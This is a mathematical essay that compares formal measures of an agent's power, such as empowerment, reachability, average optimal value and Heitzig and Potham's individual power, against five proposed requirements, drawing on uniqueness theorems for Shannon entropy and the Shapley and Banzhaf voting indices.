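# Can one formal measure of power meet every requirement proposed for it?

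## Measures of power and the five requirements placed on them

A measure of power is a mathematical function that takes a description of an agent's situation and returns a score for how much the agent could bring about. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software, as long as its actions affect what happens next. Researchers in artificial life, machine learning and philosophy have proposed several such measures since 2005, for different purposes.

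In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) wanted a formula for preparedness that a robot could follow when it has no particular task. Their example is a corkscrew, which most people would say is better to own than not, even with no bottle to open. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted a penalty for machines that close off possibilities while carrying out a task. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) asked whether agents with very different goals would all tend to seek power, which they had to define before they could prove anything. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) want AI systems to raise the power of the people around them without having to find out those people's goals.

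In all four cases, the score has to be set before anyone knows the agent's goal. If the goal were known, the score could simply be how well the agent could do at it. Without the goal, someone has to decide how to count options, how to treat options that work only some of the time, and how far ahead to look. Different decisions give different formulas, which sometimes rank two situations in opposite order.

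### States, actions and menus

Writers on power describe a situation in one of two ways. The first comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. It has a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts, so that something t steps from now has weight γ^t. This model is usually called a Markov decision process, and it normally includes rewards. Turner and colleagues leave the rewards out because they do not want to assume what the agent's goals are.

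Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works with a decision tree instead. An outcome is a way things may finally turn out, and a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Each strategy that the agent could follow through the tree produces one lottery. The agent's menu is the set of all the lotteries it can choose from in this way. Suppose that one door leads to a sure prize and another to a coin toss between the prize and nothing. The menu then holds those two lotteries and every mixture of them, since the agent can roll a die to decide which door to open. An agent with utility function u gets from a menu M the value

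max over lotteries l in M of Σ l(o) · u(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o. This is the expected utility of its best lottery.

A menu is a simpler description than one in terms of states, because it leaves out when things happen and how many different buttons have the same effect. This is convenient for most questions about power, but questions about time require the description in terms of states.

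### Reachability, empowerment and average optimal value

The simplest thing to ask about a state is where the agent can still get to from it. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γ^N],

where E is the expected value and N is the number of steps that π takes to get from x to y; if the agent never arrives, γ^N counts as zero. An agent that is certain to arrive in three steps, with γ at 0.9, has a reachability of 0.9³, or 0.729. If it arrives in three steps with probability one half and otherwise never, the figure is about 0.36. With γ equal to 1 timing drops out, and R is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach y.

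This gives one number for each pair of states. To score x, we have to combine these numbers, for instance by averaging over y, and Krakovna and colleagues do something close to this. In one of their test environments, an agent must push a box out of its way, either into a corner or to the side, and it can't restore the exact starting state after either move. A penalty that depends only on the reachability of the starting state is therefore the same for both moves. Their relative reachability measure averages, over all states, the loss in R compared with a baseline in which the agent does nothing. This average is larger for the corner, because the agent can no longer reach any state with the box somewhere else.

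Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, comes from information theory. The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is its uncertainty in bits; a fair coin has one bit. The mutual information between an action A and the later state S′ is H(S′) − H(S′ | A), that is, the uncertainty about the later state less the uncertainty that remains once one knows the action. Empowerment in state s is the largest value this difference can take over all ways of randomizing the action there:

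Emp(s) = max over p(a) of [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)].

Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel from A to S′. The maximizing distribution p(a) is used only to compute the score, and the agent need not follow it. To look n steps ahead, A stands for a sequence of n actions. In the maze that Klyubin and colleagues used as their first example, the agent can step in four directions or stay put, so there are 5^n sequences. When every sequence has one definite result, H(S′ | A) is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. When the results are noisy, one has to compute the capacity with an iterative algorithm.

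Papers differ in how they treat actions and results. Salge and colleagues take S′ to be the agent's later sensor reading, so influence the agent cannot perceive does not count. They also fix the sequence of actions in advance. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, let each action depend on what has happened so far and take the whole sequence of states as the result.

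Turner and colleagues measure power by how well an agent could do. A reward function R gives each state a number, and the optimal value V(s, R, γ) is the largest expected sum of rewards, discounted by γ, that any policy can collect from state s. Since nobody knows R, they draw it at random from some distribution and average V over the draws. One motivation is the case of an agent that receives a new task from this distribution at intervals, with free time in between. The agent does best if it spends that time moving to the state with the highest average.

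The raw average has two flaws. It includes R(s), the reward for the state where the agent already is and about which it can do nothing. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). Turner and colleagues therefore subtract R(s) and rescale:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, R, γ) − R(s)].

After the subtraction, the remaining weights γ, γ², … add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the sum into a weighted average of future rewards. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

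### One sure outcome, or a choice between two

Suppose the agent's next step takes it to a state where it stays forever. In the first situation only one such state is available, while in the second the agent can choose freely between two.

Empowerment is 0 bits in the first situation because the later state is the same whatever the agent does. In the second, an agent that picks each action half the time produces a later state with one bit of entropy. The action fully determines that state, so empowerment is 1 bit.

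For average optimal value, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. With one destination, the agent collects that state's reward at every step after the current one. The expected value of V − R(s) is γ/(1 − γ) × 1/2, and normalizing cancels the discount rate, so POWER is 1/2. With two destinations, the agent goes to whichever has the higher reward. The probability that both rewards are at most x is x², so the higher one has density 2x, and its mean is the integral of 2x² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. The discount rate cancels here too, so POWER is 2/3.

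For a free choice among k sure outcomes, the same steps give log₂ k bits and k/(k + 1). Both scores rise with k, so they rank these choices in the same order, but the spacing differs a good deal. Going from two outcomes to three adds 0.585 bits to one score and 1/12 to the other. The scores also differ when there is only one outcome, where they are 0 bits and 1/2. Turner and colleagues prove that the mean reward, here 1/2, is the lowest value POWER can take, and that a state has this value only if the agent's choices there make no difference.

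When outcomes are random, empowerment and average optimal value can rank two agents in opposite orders. Suppose an agent has three buttons, each of which leads to one of three equally likely states, with nine different states in all. The final state always reveals which button the agent pressed, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, compared with 1 bit for two sure outcomes. But the expected reward from each button is the average of three rewards. Such averages cluster around 1/2, and the best of three has a mean of about 0.642, which is less than the 2/3 for two sure outcomes. This agent therefore has more power than the one with two sure outcomes by empowerment, but less by average optimal value.

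### The five requirements

To decide which of two such rankings is better, people usually list properties that any acceptable measure should have. Five properties come up often, each with a weak form and a strong form that includes the weak one.

| Requirement | Weak form | Strong form adds | Reason for wanting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Enlarging the menu never lowers power. | A real enlargement always raises it. | An agent can leave a new option unused. |
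| Reliability | Sensitivity: power rises when the agent can bring about an outcome with higher probability. | Preference: power rises when attainment probability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. | An ability that often fails is not much of an ability. |
| Goal independence | The measure does not depend on which goals the agent actually has. | Neutrality: swapping the labels of outcomes or goals leaves power unchanged. | The measure is for agents whose goals nobody knows. |
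| Representation invariance | Noise refinement, which splits an outcome into variants among which chance decides, leaves power unchanged. | So does choice refinement, which splits it into variants among which the agent can choose, though the difference is irrelevant. | The list of outcomes is the work of whoever builds the model. |
| Horizon robustness | Beyond some horizon the ranking of situations stops changing. | The ranking is the same at every horizon and every discount rate. | How far to look ahead is the modeller's decision too. |

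The weak form of monotonicity is hard to dispute. Tarsney's first definition of power relies only on inclusion, so one situation confers at least as much power as another if its menu contains the other's. The strong form requires care about what counts as a "real" enlargement of the menu. Adding a mixture of lotteries already on the menu does not count, because the agent could already produce that mixture by rolling a die.

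Empowerment meets the weak form but fails the strong one. A menu that offers outcome a for sure and a coin toss between b and c has an empowerment of 1 bit, because the two options never lead to the same outcome. Adding a coin toss between a and b is a real enlargement, because b and c are equally likely in every mixture of the old lotteries. It also helps some agents, such as one that values b at 1, a at 0.9 and c at 0, which could get 0.9 before and can now get 0.95. Yet empowerment stays at 1 bit, because the new lottery overlaps with both old ones, and using it would only make the agent's choice harder to infer from the outcome. Average optimal value does rise in such cases, provided that the distribution of rewards leaves out no pattern of rewards. Tarsney proves more generally that for any real enlargement, there is a utility function for which the larger menu is strictly better, and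 that the same holds for all utility functions close enough to it.

The weak form of the reliability requirement is that a rise in the chance of success, say from 0.8 to 0.9, should increase measured power. The strong form is that shifting probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should also increase it. Suppose an agent could attain one goal with probability 0.4 and another with probability 0.6, and these change to 0.3 and 0.7. A measure that adds the probabilities gives 1 both times, so it meets the weak form but not the strong one. Heitzig and Potham require the strong form. They describe it as the dual of the Pigou–Dalton principle in welfare economics, under which a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement. Their example is that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses.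 The example seems right, but the strong form goes well beyond requiring that a higher chance of success increase power.

A measure can meet the weak form of goal independence without meeting neutrality if it treats some goals as likelier than others. For example, an analyst who has never met the agent might expect most agents to care more about a than about b, and so draw the reward of a from between 0.5 and 1 and that of b from between 0 and 0.5. A menu with only a then has an average optimal value of 0.75, and a menu with only b has 0.25. This calculation meets the weak form because it doesn't refer to the agent's actual goals, but it fails neutrality, which requires the two menus to tie. Tarsney observes that the ordinary word "power" is ambiguous here, since it can mean the ability to bring about what one desires. For predicting an agent whose goals are unknown, though, he thinks it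 should not matter which particular outcomes the agent can bring about, and he formalizes this as permutation invariance. Average optimal value satisfies it when the rewards of all states are independent draws from one distribution, as in the calculations with 1/2 and 2/3. Heitzig and Potham apply neutrality to a list of possible goals rather than to outcomes, so the result depends on which goals are listed.

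A milder problem related to representation invariance concerns duplicate actions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last to another. The mutual information is about 0.08 bits if all actions are equally likely. The channel capacity is 1 bit, because the maximization puts half of the probability on the last action. Duplicate actions are thus harmless to empowerment, and a menu does not record them. Duplicate outcomes are harder to handle. In noise refinement, "the parcel arrives" might be split into "arrives in rain" and "arrives in sunshine", when the sender has no control over the weather. In choice refinement, the sender might pick the colour of the string, which nobody cares about.

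An exchange on the podcast AXRP shows how much can depend on this. Turner had argued that in Pac-Man most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, because a living player can still reach many different final screens. The host, Daniel Filan, asked what happens if the final screen reads only "game over", with no score and no picture of the board. This change leaves the play the same but reduces the number of endings in the description to one. Turner agreed that, with only one ending to reach, the argument fails for an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward.

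All three measures depend on a time parameter, which is the number of steps n in empowerment and the discount rate γ in the other two. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore gives a system's empowerment relative to a horizon and a convention about resolution. Turner and colleagues object to empowerment partly because they consider the choice of n arbitrary, but γ is arguably just as arbitrary unless it is the agent's own discount rate. Heitzig and Potham have a condition narrower than horizon robustness, called delay invariance, which requires that discounting all of an agent's capabilities by the same factor not change the order of two situations. This covers two situations delayed by the same number of steps. It does not settle how to compare an agent who can act now with one who has to wait for a better choice, which is the kind of case for which people want horizon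 robustness.

### Three questions about a set of axioms

Choosing a form for each requirement produces a list of axioms. The axioms are satisfiable if at least one measure meets them all, which a single example proves. They pick out a unique measure if exactly one does, which takes an example and a proof that no other measure qualifies. They are impossible to satisfy if no measure meets them all, and proving this requires ruling out every function, including those nobody has written down yet. The fact that empowerment and average optimal value each fail some requirement is therefore not, alone, evidence of impossibility.

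The function that gives every situation the score 0 meets four of the five weak forms: it never falls when a menu grows, is neutral between all labels, does not change under either kind of refinement, and ranks situations identically at every horizon. It fails only reliability sensitivity. An interesting list therefore needs at least one axiom that requires power to go up under some condition, and the difficulty lies in combining such axioms with those that require it to stay the same. Strengthening a requirement can only remove measures from the set that qualifies. A measure that met all the strong forms would therefore show that both the strong and the weak forms can be met together, but an impossibility theorem for the strong forms would leave the question open for the weak ones.

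A proof of uniqueness also requires a definition of when two measures count as the same. For example, log₂ k and k/(k + 1) are different functions, but they rank menus of sure outcomes in the same order. A proof that fixes only the ranking allows both, and choosing between them requires further axioms about units or how scores combine.

There are four answers to whether the requirements are compatible. Heitzig and Potham hold that suitable axioms single out one formula, up to a parameter or two, and they call the result individual power. A second answer is that the requirements conflict, which anyone familiar with social choice theory's impossibility theorems about voting is likely to expect. Tarsney holds that only a partial ranking is objective, so some pairs of situations can't be ranked by power without specifying something about the agent's goals. The fourth answer is that there are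 several concepts of power. This fits the work of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who treat empowerment and individual power as answers to different questions.

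## The hope for a uniqueness theorem: entropy and the Shapley value

Heitzig and Potham's answer, that suitable axioms single out one measure of power, has good precedents. In 1948 Claude Shannon stated three conditions for a measure of uncertainty and proved that only one formula meets them, apart from the choice of unit. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley did the same for the payoff that each player in a group can expect from cooperating. Both started from notions about as vague as power, and their conditions look harmless. Shannon's formula, entropy, is also used to define empowerment, and political scientists use a version of Shapley's to measure the power of voters.

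### Shannon's three conditions

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, asked how uncertain one should be about which of several events will occur, given only their probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. The measure H had to meet three conditions:

- Continuity: H is a continuous function of the probabilities.
- Growth: when all n events are equally likely, H increases with n.
- Grouping: if one breaks a choice down into two successive choices, H for the whole is the weighted sum of H for the parts.

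Shannon illustrates grouping with three events of probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One could toss a fair coin to decide whether the first event occurs and, if it doesn't, pick between the other two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The second choice comes up only half the time, so

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + 1/2 · H(2/3, 1/3).

The theorem is that only functions of the form H = −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ meet all three conditions. The positive constant K sets the unit.

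The proof starts with equally likely events. Let A(n) be the value of H for n of them. One can choose among s^m equally likely events in m stages, with s branches at each stage, so grouping gives A(s^m) = m · A(s). Logarithms have this property, and Shannon shows that no other increasing function does. For any two numbers s and t, and any n, there is an m for which s^m ≤ t^n < s^(m+1). Because A and the logarithm are both increasing, A(t)/A(s) and log t / log s both lie between m/n and (m+1)/n. With s = 2, t = 3 and n = 10, for instance, 3^10 is 59,049, between 2^15 and 2^16, so both ratios are between 1.5 and 1.6. As n grows, the gap between the bounds, 1/n, shrinks to zero, so the two ratios must be equal and A(t) = K log t.

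Unequal probabilities then follow from equal ones. For 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, imagine six equally likely tickets, of which three belong to the first event, two to the second and one to the third. The uncertainty about the ticket is K log 6. One can also learn the event first and the ticket afterwards, and grouping requires both routes to give the same total:

K log 6 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + K (1/2 · log 3 + 1/3 · log 2 + 1/6 · log 1).

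Every term in the equation except H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) is already known, so we can solve for it and get 1.46 bits. The same method works for any rational probabilities, and continuity extends the result to irrational ones.

### Rényi's family

Grouping is a strong condition. A weaker one that sounds almost the same is additivity: the uncertainty about two independent experiments is the sum of the uncertainties about each. Rényi (1961), in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, looked at what happens when additivity takes the place of grouping. He kept the other conditions in a form due to Fadeev, namely that the order of the events doesn't matter, that H(p, 1 − p) is continuous, and that a fair coin has one bit. Infinitely many measures then qualify, among them

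H_α = 1/(1 − α) × log₂ Σ pₖ^α

for every positive α other than 1. It is easy to see why they are additive. The joint probabilities of two independent experiments are products pⱼqₖ, so the sum of their α-th powers factors into (Σ pⱼ^α)(Σ qₖ^α), and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. As α approaches 1, H_α approaches Shannon's entropy. At any other α grouping fails. With α = 2, Shannon's three-event example has an entropy of 1.36 bits when one computes it directly and 1.42 when one computes it in two stages.

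All these measures give log₂ n for n equally likely events, the cases with which Shannon's proof begins. When the probabilities are unequal, the measures differ and can rank two distributions in opposite orders. For example, a fair coin has one bit at every α. A lottery with one event of probability 0.8 and four of probability 0.05 each has 1.12 bits of Shannon entropy, more than the coin, but only 0.62 bits at α = 2, where the most likely event counts for more.

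Rényi also worked out what one has to add to additivity to get Shannon's formula. He allowed incomplete distributions, whose probabilities sum to less than 1, and showed that a single event of probability p then has entropy log₂(1/p). Shannon's entropy is the ordinary average of these quantities, weighted by probability, while an exponential average gives H_α. Rényi proved that his other postulates allow only ordinary and exponential averages for a closely related quantity, the information gained in moving from one distribution to another. *An Intrinsic Characterization of Shannon's and Rényi's Entropy* (2024) reaches a similar division, but starts from grouping and splits it into additivity and a second rule that involves only one distribution. According to this paper, all characterizations of Shannon's entropy include grouping, which it calls the chain rule.

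So the uniqueness theorem for entropy is only as convincing as the grouping requirement. Shannon did not rely much on the theorem, which he called "in no way necessary for the present theory". He expected the definition's implications to justify it. One of these is that among long messages of N symbols from a source with entropy H per symbol, only about 2^(HN) are at all likely. An engineer who needs to know how many messages a code must cover therefore has a reason to use Shannon's formula that doesn't depend on intuitions about uncertainty.

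### Shapley's axioms and the unanimity games

A cooperative game gives every coalition S of players a number v(S), the amount its members can secure together. The empty coalition gets 0. A value φ turns the game into one number φᵢ(v) for each player i. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, uses the four axioms that are now standard:

- Efficiency: the players' numbers add up to v(N), where N is the coalition of all players.
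- Symmetry: players with interchangeable roles get the same number.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything to any coalition gets 0.
- Additivity: φ(v + w) = φ(v) + φ(w) for any two games v and w.

Shapley used only three axioms, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Shapley value* explains, because his efficiency axiom also covered null players. It applies to any coalition T such that v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every S, which means that players outside T contribute nothing. It requires the numbers assigned to T's members to add up to v(T). Adding a null player to T gives another such coalition with the same total, so the null player's number must be 0.

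The proof that these axioms leave only one value starts with the unanimity game u_T, in which a coalition gets 1 if it contains all of T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are null and get 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts, which add up to 1 by efficiency. Each member therefore gets 1/|T|, where |T| is the size of T. In the multiple c · u_T, each member gets c/|T|.

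Every game is a sum of such multiples. One finds the coefficients by working up from the smallest coalitions: c_T is v(T) minus the coefficients of all smaller coalitions inside T. Additivity then gives

φᵢ(v) = Σ c_T/|T|, summed over all coalitions T that contain i.

The Shapley value is the only value that meets all four axioms. It equals player i's marginal contribution, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), averaged over all the orders in which the players could join one by one, where S is the set of players who joined before i. The contributions in each order add up to v(N), so their averages do too, as the efficiency axiom requires. The other three axioms are easy to check.

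### One voting game and two indices

A voting game is a cooperative game in which v(S) is 1 if the coalition S has enough votes to pass a proposal and 0 if it doesn't. The Shapley value of such a game is called the Shapley–Shubik index. If voters join a coalition one at a time, a voter's index is the share of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal, meaning that the coalition starts to win when that voter joins.

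Suppose A has two votes, B and C have one each, and a proposal needs three. The winning coalitions are AB, AC and ABC, so

v = u_AB + u_AC − u_ABC,

where the last term corrects for counting the full coalition twice. A gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, while B and C get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each. Counting orders gives the same result, since A is pivotal in the four of the six orders in which A does not come first.

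The main rival is the Banzhaf index. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, traces it to Lionel Penrose in 1946 and to John Banzhaf, who reinvented it in 1965. The index is the probability that a voter can swing the result if every other voter decides by tossing a fair coin. B and C can vote in four ways, and A makes a difference in all of them except when both vote no, so A has 3/4. B makes a difference only when A votes yes and C votes no, so B has 1/4, and so does C. These scores add up to 5/4, but rescaling them does not remove the disagreement, because A still has three times as much power as B by the Banzhaf index and four times as much by the Shapley–Shubik index.

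The Banzhaf index has a uniqueness theorem too. Additivity is of no use within voting games, because the sum of two of them gives some coalitions a 2. Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, sets out the substitute that Pradeep Dubey introduced in 1975, called transfer. For two voting games v and w, let v ∨ w be the game in which a coalition wins if it wins in either, and v ∧ w the game in which it wins if it wins in both. Transfer requires

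φ(v ∨ w) + φ(v ∧ w) = φ(v) + φ(w).

The transfer axiom requires that adding the same winning coalitions to two different games change power by the same amount. The Shapley–Shubik index is the only index that satisfies transfer, efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom. In *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, Dubey and Shapley (1979) replace efficiency with the requirement that the scores add up to the total number of swings in the game, counted over all voters, and keep the other three axioms. In the example, this gives scores of 3, 1 and 1. Dividing each score by four, the number of ways the other voters can split, gives the probabilities above.

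Symmetry and the null player axiom give each member of a unanimity game with t members some number a(t), and everyone else 0. Transfer then fixes the values in every other voting game in terms of these numbers. In the example, A gets 2a(2) − a(3), and B and C each get a(2) − a(3). The three shared axioms don't restrict a(t) any further, so the axiom about the total must determine it. Efficiency makes a(t) equal to 1/t. Setting the total by the number of swings instead makes it 1/2^(t−1), the probability that all t − 1 other members vote yes.

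| Index | a(2) | a(3) | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |

Dubey and Shapley's result does not depend on wording their axiom in terms of swings, which are what the Banzhaf index counts. One could object that this wording comes close to assuming the answer, but Laruelle and Valenciano (2001), in *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited*, characterize both indices with axioms that they consider more transparent, and again the two lists differ in only one axiom. Another way to derive the Banzhaf index replaces the axiom about the total with a rule for two-tier votes, under which a citizen's power is their power over a delegate multiplied by the delegate's power in the assembly.

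### Young's monotonicity axiom

Monotonicity is one of the requirements proposed for measures of power. In *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985), Peyton Young derived the Shapley value from a monotonicity axiom without using additivity or the null player axiom. Under this axiom, the number assigned to a player must not fall if the game changes so that the player's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. The Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient value that satisfies the axiom.

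The proof in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young 1982) first applies monotonicity in both directions, which shows that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games must get the same number in both. In the game where every coalition gets 0, symmetry and efficiency give everyone 0. A null player's marginal contributions are all 0 in any game, just as they are in that one, so a null player always gets 0.

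The rest of the proof is by induction on the number of unanimity games in the sum, and it requires that v may take any values. The example shows how a step works. B is null in u_AC, so dropping that term from v doesn't change B's marginal contributions, and hence doesn't change B's number. This leaves u_AB − u_ABC. C is null in u_AB, so C has the same number here as in −u_ABC, where the three players split −1 equally and C gets −1/3. A and B are interchangeable in u_AB − u_ABC, and the three numbers add up to 0, so A and B get 1/6 each. B therefore gets 1/6 in the original game. C does too, by symmetry, and efficiency leaves 2/3 for A.

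Every step of this argument uses efficiency. The Banzhaf index is also symmetric, and it is monotonic in Young's sense because it too is an average of marginal contributions. The only axiom it fails is efficiency. Monotonicity is powerful here because efficiency fixes the total, so one player's gain must come from the others.

The efficiency axiom, which fixes the voters' total power, is a substantive assumption, but it can be weakened. In *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom*, Einy and Haimanko (2011) require only that when one voter gains power, some other voter loses some. The Shapley–Shubik index is the only one that satisfies this requirement together with transfer, symmetry and a slightly stronger null player axiom. It is less clear whether the weaker assumption is right. Suppose three voters switch from unanimity to majority rule. Each voter's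 chance of being able to swing the result rises from 1/4 to 1/2, so by the Banzhaf index everyone has gained power. By the Shapley–Shubik index, everyone has 1/3 both before and after. The Shapley–Shubik result makes sense if power is a share of a fixed prize, and the Banzhaf result makes sense if power is influence over the result of the vote.

Requirements that a score stay the same under a change of description don't single out one measure either. Abe shows that if one adds self-duality, one need demand transfer only for games in which nobody has a veto. Self-duality requires power to be the same whether one lists the coalitions that can pass a proposal or those that can block one. The Banzhaf index is self-dual too. In the example, the blocking coalitions are those that contain A, or both B and C, and the swing probabilities are again 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4.

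### What could take the place of grouping or efficiency?

Both uniqueness proofs start with cases so symmetrical that there is little to decide, and both need a further axiom about how scores combine or what they add up to. Shannon's proof relies almost entirely on grouping. Shapley's uses additivity to extend the result from unanimity games to all others, but it needs efficiency to fix the values, and Young proved uniqueness without additivity while keeping efficiency. None of the five requirements on measures of power sets a total or a rule for combining scores. Axioms that single out one measure will probably have to include something of this kind.

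A fixed total is a poor candidate for an axiom. A single agent choosing from a menu has nobody to share a total with. If the total power of a whole society were fixed, no bridge or vaccine could give everybody more power, and an AI system that raised some people's power would have to lower someone else's. Dubey and Shapley let the total vary with the situation, but this doesn't help with a single agent. The total is then just that agent's power, so the axiom would have to contain the whole definition of power.

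A rule for choices in stages looks more promising. Let f(k) be the power of an agent with a free choice among k sure outcomes. If the agent first picks one of m rooms and then one of n outcomes inside it, there are mn outcomes in all. Suppose that power adds up over the two stages, so that f(mn) = f(m) + f(n), and that f increases with k. Shannon's argument about equally likely events then applies and leaves only f(k) = K log k, where K is a positive constant. Average optimal value fails this test. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, it gives 6/7 for six outcomes, but its values for two and three outcomes add up to 2/3 + 3/4 = 17/12. However, someone who favours average optimal value has no reason to accept the rule, which makes power grow by the same amount each time the number of outcomes doubles. An average of rewards that never exceed 1 can't keep doing that. The rule also settles only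 the spacing of these scores, because the assumption that f increases with k already fixes their order.

Rooms of different sizes are harder. Grouping weights each second-stage choice by the probability of reaching it, but here the agent decides which room to enter, so the description of the situation contains no such probability. Empowerment gets one by maximizing. Suppose two rooms have no outcome in common, their empowerments are C₁ and C₂, and the agent enters the first with probability q. By grouping, the information that the outcome carries about the agent's actions is at most

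H(q, 1 − q) + q · C₁ + (1 − q) · C₂,

and choosing the best q gives log₂(2^C₁ + 2^C₂). With one outcome in the first room and two in the second, C₁ is 0 and C₂ is 1, and the formula gives log₂ 3, which is correct for three sure outcomes. One could adopt this formula as an axiom for power in general. It would fix the score of every menu of sure outcomes, once a single sure outcome scores 0.

It would not fix the value of options that overlap or sometimes fail, such as a choice between a 0.9 and a 0.6 chance of the same prize. Shapley could extend his value from unanimity games to all games because every game is a sum of unanimity games. A measure of power cannot be extended in the same way from menus of sure outcomes to all menus, because no sequence of free choices among sure outcomes produces an unreliable option. A uniqueness proof for power therefore needs at least one more axiom to set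 the value of unreliable options.

Heitzig and Potham rely on additivity over independent parts of a situation, a condition closer to Rényi's than to Shannon's. Rényi's family of entropies suggests that this condition will leave a parameter free, and that the parameter's value will affect the measure for unreliable outcomes but not for sure ones.

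## An existing derivation of a power measure from axioms

In August 2026 Heitzig and Potham published a derivation of a measure of individual power from two sets of axioms. It resembles Shannon's derivation of entropy. The first set concerns a person's capability of attaining a single goal, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The second set concerns how to combine the capabilities for all possible goals into one score. Heitzig and Potham apply the measure to humans, but the mathematics would be the same for any agent.

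Heitzig and Potham had proposed nearly the same formula a year earlier, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). In that paper they derived only part of the formula from axioms and chose the rest largely for the incentives it would give a machine.

### Capability

The derivation applies to games with finitely many states, none of which can recur. A goal is the set of states in which some proposition is true, such as "the box is in the corner". The measure sums over a list of goals called the goal family. Heitzig and Potham require every state to lie in at least one goal on the list, a condition that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call coverage. The measure also needs a model of what the person would do if they had a given goal. The model may allow for mistakes, and the person need not actually have any of the goals.

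Let C(s, g) be the person's capability, in state s, of attaining goal g. Together, the axioms C1 to C6 require the following:

- C(s, g) is 1 if g already holds in s, and 0 if the person has no chance of attaining it.
- Otherwise C(s, g) depends only on the probability distribution of the person's capability in the next state. It rises continuously and strictly as that distribution improves, by the same rule in every game.
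- If two such distributions have a part in common, replacing that part in both does not change which of them gives the higher capability.
- A goal that is certain but one step away has a capability below 1.

The condition about common parts is the independence axiom of expected utility theory, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies. It gives two increasing functions, a and b, such that

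C(s, g) = b(E[a(C(s′, g))]),

where s′ is the next state. Many pairs of functions qualify. Heitzig and Potham take the simplest, in which a leaves its argument alone and b multiplies by a discount rate γ:

C(s, g) = γ · E[C(s′, g)].

The recursion starts from 1 in states where g holds and from 0 in final states where it doesn't. Capability is then E[γ^N], where N is the number of steps the person takes to attain g. For a perfect planner and a single-state goal, this is the reachability that Krakovna and colleagues use.

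### From capabilities to one score

Seven axioms, I1 to I7, concern the combination of capabilities:

- **I1–I3:** Power depends only on the list of capabilities, whichever goals they belong to. It is continuous and rises strictly with each capability. If two situations have the same capability for some goal, its value does not affect which situation gives more power.
- **I4:** Adding a goal that the person cannot attain leaves power unchanged.
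- **I5, reliability preference:** Power rises when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one.
- **I6, delay invariance:** Discounting all capabilities by the same factor does not change the order of two situations.
- **I7, additivity:** If a situation consists of two independent parts, and each goal combines one goal from each part, the power in the whole is the sum of the power in the parts.

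I1–I3 make the trade-off between two goals independent of the capability for any third. For example, if capabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 for two goals give more power than 0.6 and 0.5 when the capability for a third goal is 0.1, they must also do so when it is 0.8. A theorem of Gérard Debreu's then implies that power has the form F(Σ f(C)), where F and f are continuous and strictly increasing. I4 makes f the same for lists of every length and makes f(0) = 0.

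I5 requires f(0.3) + f(0.7) to be greater than f(0.4) + f(0.6), and likewise for every other shift of this kind, so f must be strictly convex.

I6 excludes most convex functions. For example, if f(x) = (x + x²)/2, one goal with a capability of 0.9 contributes 0.855 to the sum, while two goals with capabilities of 0.5 together contribute 0.75. If a common discount shrinks all capabilities to a fifth, the single goal has 0.18 and contributes 0.106, while the two goals have 0.1 each and together contribute 0.11. This reverses the order, which I6 forbids. The order can't change if f(x) = x^ζ, because a common factor γ then multiplies every sum by γ^ζ. Apart from constants, the only other functions that preserve the order in this way for positive x are log x and −x^(−ζ). Neither is allowed, because f(0) has to be 0 and both go to minus infinity as x approaches 0. Convexity then requires ζ > 1.

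I7 determines the outer function. Let X and Y be the sums Σ C^ζ for the two parts of the situation. If the capability for a combined goal is the product of the two separate capabilities, the sum for the whole is XY, just as the sums factor for Rényi's entropies. Additivity then requires F(XY) = F(X) + F(Y), so F is a logarithm. In bits, individual power is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all goals g in the family.

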